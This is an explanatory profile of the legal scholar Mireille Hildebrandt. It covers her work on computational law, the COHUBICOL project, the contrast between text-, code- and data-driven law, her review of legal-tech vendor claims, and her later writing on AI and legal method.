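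Shannon wanted to send messages quickly, which meant removing any signs that the receiver could reconstruct, such as some of the vowels in a sentence. Hildebrandt thinks law needs some redundancy. Statutes, judgments and general principles overlap, which gives judges room to adjust the meaning of a rule when an unexpected case comes up. Compressing them all into one precise instruction removes that room.

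Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was more interested in using information for control. Hildebrandt's main example is A/B testing. A company sends half its visitors to one version of a web page and half to another, perhaps with a button in a different place, and keeps whichever version sells more. Software can repeat this indefinitely without the visitors noticing. She expects the practice to spread to physical surroundings, and raises the possibility of testing different sentences on convicted criminals to see which produce the best behaviour.

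Hildebrandt argues that law is information in two senses. It informs people about the consequences of what they do, and it also produces those consequences. For example, when a buyer registers the deed to a house, the law makes the buyer its owner. Software that searches judgments or predicts rulings only informs people about legal consequences, unless officials start to act on its output.

Dutch courts had already faced a version of this problem. In February 2014 an appeal court held that a decision made by software alone didn't count as the responsible official's. In June, in a similar case, the same court attributed the decision to the official because he was responsible for the system. Hildebrandt notes that the software probably didn't use machine learning. If it had, it would presumably be harder to determine who made the decision, since the official might be unable to explain the result.

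She doesn't object to prediction as such. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as a prediction of what courts will do, which helps people plan their lives. But, following Kerr, she points out that tax and criminal justice authorities now use prediction on the people subject to the law. People constantly anticipate how others will anticipate them, but they can't do this with these systems. Judges' minds may be hidden too, but judges have to give reasons in a language that the parties share.

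She also doesn't object to bias in the sense of starting assumptions. The computer scientist David Wolpert showed that no learning method is best for every problem, and training data can't include the future, so every system has to assume something. Hildebrandt considers assumptions dangerous when nobody can see or test them. She asks for open source code and alternative algorithms, so that people can contest a system's defaults and reset them.

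Open code is probably the less useful of the two. A machine learning system's behavior depends largely on its training data, so a person who has lost a benefit is unlikely to learn much by reading the program. A second model that reaches a different answer would give that person grounds to contest the decision.

### Privacy and the "incomputable self"

Hildebrandt developed the idea of competing models in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), which she first presented in Tel Aviv in 2018. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she wants a concept of privacy that protects what is "uncountable, incalculable or incomputable" about people.

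Hildebrandt calls for "agonistic" machine learning, from the Greek word for a contest, in place of "agnostic" machine learning. Suppose a lender refuses a borrower because a model predicts from her late-night shopping that she will default. Another model, based on her own payment record, predicts that she won't. A lender who has only the first model can easily mistake its prediction for a fact about her. Comparing the two makes it obvious that each prediction depends on somebody's choice of data.

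"Incomputable" is a strong word, and better models may well predict people more accurately than she would like. But her argument can hold even if they do. She believes human identity is unsettled, and that this is productive because people can reconsider who they want to be. If a lender or employer acts on a prediction before someone has had that chance, that person loses something even if the prediction would have come true.

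In May 2019 she raised the question "What if privacy is incomputable?" at a workshop called "Beyond Differential Privacy" at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, a centre for theoretical computer science. Differential privacy is a mathematical method that limits what anyone can learn about an individual from statistics.

### From "Law in Cyberspace" to a textbook

Hildebrandt taught a master's course called "Law in Cyberspace" to computer science students at Radboud from 2011 to 2019. She regarded these students as future architects of the onlife world. She explained in the Chorley Lecture that she wanted them to know how lawyers think and what law does, but didn't aim to turn them into lawyers.

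The course led to *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk*, which Oxford University Press published in 2020 and made free to read online. Hildebrandt first explains what law is and how private, public and criminal law differ. She then covers the areas programmers are most likely to encounter, including data protection, cybercrime, copyright and liability for faulty software. Later chapters discuss open questions, such as whether an AI system could be a legal person. Chapter 10 contrasts "legal by design" with legal protection by design, so students learn her own position as well as the established law.

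FARI's speaker biography calls her textbook on law for computer scientists the first comprehensive one of its kind, though such biographies are usually favorable. Hildebrandt taught a tutorial on the subject at an advanced AI course in 2021, and she and Arno De Bois wrote a chapter on it for a 2023 volume of lectures on AI. In *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, she argued in 2021 that computer science degrees should include law and the rule of law.

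She was also a general co-chair of the 2020 ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, according to LSTS's *Research Line 1*. The conference brings together computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists who study how automated systems treat people.

The same year she and Kieron O'Hara, a philosopher working in computer science at Southampton, edited *Life and the Law in the Era of Data-Driven Agency*. Its contributors come from law, philosophy, politics, media studies and computer science, and one chapter is a conversation between the two editors. Brownsword, one of the five reviewers of her 2015 book, writes in an endorsement on the publisher's page that "Text is not yet dead" and describes the new book as a follow-up.

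## What did her European project produce, and what has she done since retiring?

In 2018 the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, awarded Hildebrandt an Advanced Grant for her project Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law, or COHUBICOL. The grant was worth 2.5 million euros, according to UNSW, the Australian university where she lectured that December. The project ran from January 2019 to December 2023. According to VUB, the project's lawyers worked there and its computer scientists worked at Radboud.

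Computational law is the use of computer code or machine learning to state, apply, enforce or predict law. Hildebrandt's team asked what would happen to the rule of law if courts, officials and law firms came to rely on it. They also asked whether the output of such systems should count as law at all, so they put "law" in inverted commas in their final report to the EU, *Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law* (CORDIS).

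In Radboud University's *Computer output always lags behind; law is forward-looking*, Hildebrandt recalls that by 2019 people were starting to see computers as the answer to courts' workload. The European Court of Human Rights at one point had a backlog of 16,000 cases, and software that predicted outcomes looked like a way to clear it.

In *Research Study on Computational Law*, McBride and Diver quote the grant proposal's core thesis that computational law "could transform the mode of existence of law". "Mode of existence" means how law exists and works, which Hildebrandt thinks depends partly on the technology that supports it. The thesis claims only a possibility, and in COHUBICOL's *Goals* the team describe their work on the consequences as speculation, meaning that they reason from a technology's assumptions to its likely effects without doing empirical research. They can identify where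 somebody might lose legal protection, but not how often it happens. Koops had criticised the FIDIS work on profiling for a similar limitation.

### One rule in text, code and data

Text-driven law is law as it exists now, made of written rules and judgments that people must interpret. The project compared it with code-driven law, which expresses legal rules or policies as computer code, and data-driven law, which relies on machine learning from past records.

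Suppose a statute lets an agency stop the benefit of anyone who "fails without good reason to report income". A man sells his late mother's furniture online for 900 euros and reports nothing.

Under text-driven law, an official has to decide whether the money is income and whether bereavement is a good reason for not reporting it. The man can argue that he only exchanged one kind of property for another. If the official disagrees, the man can go to court, where a judge has to choose between the two readings and give reasons that will guide later cases. In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, Hildebrandt considers this ambiguity useful because it lets people adapt an old rule to new circumstances. It also keeps the legislature from having the final say on what its statute means.

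Under code-driven law, a programmer has to answer these questions before the man sells anything. The program might treat every deposit above 200 euros as income, accept only a hospital stay as a good reason, and stop his benefit on the night the bank data arrive. Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that such systems "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke", although constitutions divide these tasks between the legislature, the administration and the courts. The man may still be able to sue, but he first has to find out that a programmer chose the 200-euro threshold.

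Code-driven law relies on the assumption that people can translate a rule into code without losing anything. This is nearly true of a tax rate or a filing deadline, but not of a term like "good reason". Code can also be faulty. In her King's College talk *From Text-Driven Law to Data- and Code-Driven Regulation*, Hildebrandt (2019) quoted a report on the Swedish public employment service. Officials noticed that their system wasn't producing letters they expected it to send to claimants, and a review found major shortcomings.

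Under data-driven law, nobody needs to define a good reason. Software searches thousands of old files for features associated with fraud, and estimates a 70 percent chance that the man is a fraudster because he recently moved house and receives a lot of online payments. A second model, trained on past judgments, might predict that he would lose in court, so he might decide not to sue.

The team identify two assumptions behind such systems: that future cases will statistically resemble past ones, and that legal texts adequately represent what courts do. Both could be wrong here. If people in the man's position rarely go to court, for instance, past judgments will contain little about cases like his.

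An agency can also combine the two technologies by writing code that stops a benefit whenever a machine learning score passes 60 percent. Hildebrandt (2020) uses a similar example and points out that somebody still has to set the threshold in advance. The computer scientist Sileno (2021) summarizes her distinction as code closing a question logically and data closing it statistically, whereas text leaves it open to dispute.

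### Checking what vendors claim

The project's most practical result is the *Typology of Legal Technologies*, a free online tool that the team published in November 2022. In it, the team analyses 30 applications, scientific papers and datasets. They focused on systems that could influence how courts, lawyers or legislators make law, and left out policing software.

Diver, McBride and colleagues (2022) explain in *FAQs & methodology* that their main interest was "legal effect", meaning what the law brings about when somebody with the right authority speaks or writes. For example, a couple becomes married when a civil servant pronounces them married. A search engine has no such authority, but it can still influence legal effect if it hides a useful precedent from a lawyer preparing a case.

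For each system, the team recorded the provider's claims, looked for evidence, and then considered technical problems and possible effects on the law. One example is their entry on Lex Machina, an American service that began as a Stanford project and now belongs to the legal publisher LexisNexis.

Lex Machina's marketing invited law firms to "predict the behavior of courts, judges, lawyers and parties". COHUBICOL's *Lex Machina* reports that in March 2022 the team found the service provided statistics about past cases but no predictions. Lawyers could use the statistics to make their own predictions. The company admitted elsewhere on its site that technology can't predict a particular case infallibly.

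The team then traced how the company produced the statistics. Its software collected court and patent records every 24 hours, converted scanned documents into text, extracted details such as who represented whom, and corrected misspelled names. Legal experts reviewed cases that the software flagged. Each automated step can introduce errors, but the team found no information on how well the components performed, and the only overview of the system came from a 2012 slide presentation. They concluded that it was hard to tell whether customers got the benefits the company promised.

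That conclusion is fair but limited, because the team didn't test the service, which may have worked well. They also warn that lawyers without statistical training may misread the figures, even if every figure is correct. If a judge has granted 60 percent of requests to dismiss a case, for example, a lawyer might take this as the chance of success, when it could just mean that the judge received many weak cases.

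The team don't keep the entries up to date, so the Typology is a poor guide to what is on the market in 2026. They intended readers to apply its questions to new products. COHUBICOL's *Casetext’s CoCounsel through the lens of the Typology*, by McBride and Masha Medvedeva, applies them to a legal assistant built on generative AI. According to FARI, a Brussels institute for AI, the method should help lawyers decide which claims to dismiss as "advertorial humbug". Hildebrandt blames buyers as well as vendors. She thinks law firms and public bodies, fearing they will miss out, often buy software they can't assess and then accept terms of service that leave them with the risk.

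### A journal that prints the reply

Hildebrandt also founded the *Journal of Cross-Disciplinary Research in Computational Law* with Laurence Diver, a postdoctoral researcher on the project with a background in law and web development. She edits the journal with the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale, and it is free for both authors and readers. Diver also designed the Typology's interface and wrote *Digisprudence*, a book about the standards that code should meet to regulate people legitimately.

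Reviewers from an author's own discipline first decide whether an article is good enough. The editors then ask someone from the other discipline for a short reply and print it with the author's response. This avoids a common weakness of cross-disciplinary work, where a lawyer's account of machine learning may get past reviewers who know no more about the subject than the author.

The journal has also published ideas that challenge Hildebrandt's own. She contrasts legal interpretation, which is open to dispute, with the execution of code. But the legal scholar Grimmelmann (2023) proposes in the journal that computers and programmers are interpreters too, and that lawyers can learn from treating software as a law-like text. Marieke Huisman, a professor of software reliability at the University of Twente, wrote the reply. If Grimmelmann is right, text and code differ less than the project's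 three categories suggest.

### Does training on past data fossilise the law?

Hildebrandt's best-known warning from this period is that relying on AI risks "fossilising the law". In her interview with Radboud University, she says that AI systems "are trained to repeat the past" and lag behind by definition, because nobody can train them on future data or constantly rewrite their code. Judges, by contrast, have to adapt the law to new circumstances without betraying the expectations that earlier decisions created.

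AI systems can produce things their data don't contain, even though no dataset contains the future. In 2026 AI models proved open mathematical conjectures. Nobody had written those proofs before, so the models can't have copied them from their training data. A model that can help find a new proof could presumably also suggest a new reading of a statute.

Hildebrandt's warning applies better to software that predicts judgments. If courts have always treated the sale of inherited furniture as income, a model trained on their rulings will probably predict that they will do so again. Judges who follow the prediction then produce more rulings of the same kind, which become training data for the next model. This could keep the law from changing even if a more capable model would have suggested a change.

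Hildebrandt also argues that changing the law requires a court whose reasoning people can contest. Suppose a model writes a persuasive new reading of "income" that excludes inherited furniture. A computer can't settle whether this reading is right the way it can check a mathematical proof, because the agency and the claimants have different interests and may disagree about what the rule is for. However inventive the software becomes, somebody with authority still has to hear both sides and give reasons that a higher court can reject. Software could still draft judgments, or perhaps even decide small claims, as long as the losing side can bring the case before a judge.

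Christiaan Baardman, a senior judge at the court of appeal in The Hague, is more enthusiastic about software in courts. In an interview in *Recht en tech* (Kool, van der Kraats and colleagues, 2024), an issue of a journal for the Dutch judiciary, he urges courts to make full use of it. He wants it to pick out cases that judges can handle faster, and to help judges prepare hearings and find information in thick files. He would also be interested in a system that catches judges' technical mistakes.

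Baardman thinks judges who use a tool like ChatGPT still have to do their main task, which is to decide whether they are willing to sign the outcome. He mentions research in which young people used ChatGPT for their schoolwork but not for their Sinterklaas poems, the personal verses Dutch families write for each other in December, because its poems missed the point. He sees doing justice as the equivalent in a judge's work, and he believes no robot will ever be responsible for that.

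Hildebrandt would agree that judges must remain responsible, but she has less confidence in what a signature guarantees. Her 2020 chapter discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely offenders are to reoffend. The judge makes the decision, but Hildebrandt warns that people tend to see computer output as objective and can be strongly influenced by it. Baardman partly concedes this, adding that judges who use ChatGPT must ask themselves whether they are equipped to assess it.

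His case for efficiency still deserves more weight than Hildebrandt gives it. A claimant who waits three years for a judgment also lacks legal protection, and software that only sorts files poses little danger to the right to contest a decision.

### Retirement and later work

The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected Hildebrandt an International Fellow in its law section in 2022. She retired from Radboud on 1 July 2024. The second term of her VUB research fellowship ended that September, and she stepped down that year as co-director of LSTS, a post she had held since 2019.

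Her article on AI and the future of legal method appeared in 2024 in the same issue as Baardman's interview. It opens with four men who had worked for the dating app Tinder and raised 2 million euros for a legal technology company. Hildebrandt argues that lawyers who simply embrace or reject such products leave the important design decisions to others. She says lawyers should know enough to ask the right questions before they buy, but don't need to become programmers.

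Despite her warning about fossils, she then sees some uses for AI in legal work. Search engines help because there is far too much legal text for anyone to read. Code may suit the parts of tax and social security law that consist of calculations, but she asks how a court could check whether the code reflects what the legislature meant.

She is more critical of systems that claim to predict judgments. Citing research by Medvedeva and others, she writes in *Recht en tech* that these systems often only identify an outcome. For example, a court usually writes its summary of the facts after reaching a decision, and may choose facts that support it. Software that infers the result from that summary hasn't predicted anything, and couldn't do the same for a pending case. This objection is stronger than the one about fossils because anyone can test it by giving the software only documents that existed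 before the judgment.

Her account of what computers can't do is less convincing. All computers run on logic gates, which process ones and zeros, and Hildebrandt argues they leave out any knowledge that can't take this form. But storing a poem as ones and zeros doesn't make it less ambiguous. Language models can set out several readings of the same clause, so the hardware doesn't force a single interpretation on the user.

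When she retired, Radboud University announced that she would prepare a monograph, *The Future of Legal Method*, over the coming year. Its planned subtitle refers to "a new legal hermeneutics", or theory of interpretation, for computational law. Developing such a theory was also COHUBICOL's overall aim.

She has stayed in touch with her Brussels colleagues. In October 2024 she took part in an online discussion of a data protection case before the EU's Court of Justice, and VUB lists her among the supervisors of a research programme on EU data protection law that runs until February 2028. The programme of a FARI conference in Brussels lists her, as professor emerita, for a half-hour keynote. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law*, a 2025 article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, cites her articles from 2008 and 2016 in discussing how technology can control behaviour.

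In September 2026 the Dutch website Beste-ID published an interview with her about law, AI, neoliberalism and ethics. *Mireille Hildebrandt over recht, de rechtstaat, kunstmatige intelligentie en ethiek* (Baijens, 2026) lists the "three questions of Hildebrandt" about any innovation: which problem it solves and for whom, which problem it leaves unsolved and whose problem that is, and which new problems it creates and for whom.

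The shorter version she presented to lawyers in Sydney in 2018 asked about the problems but not whose they were. COMPAS, which she also discussed on that visit, shows why it is useful to ask whose they are. The program gives courts a quick estimate of risk, but it doesn't help defendants who want to know how it reached their score, because the software is proprietary. Hildebrandt also told UNSW that it gave black offenders who didn't reoffend higher risk scores than white offenders who didn't. The three questions don't determine how to weigh the benefit to courts against the harm the program's mistakes do to defendants, but Hildebrandt said that answering them requires talking to the people affected, including suspects and defendants.
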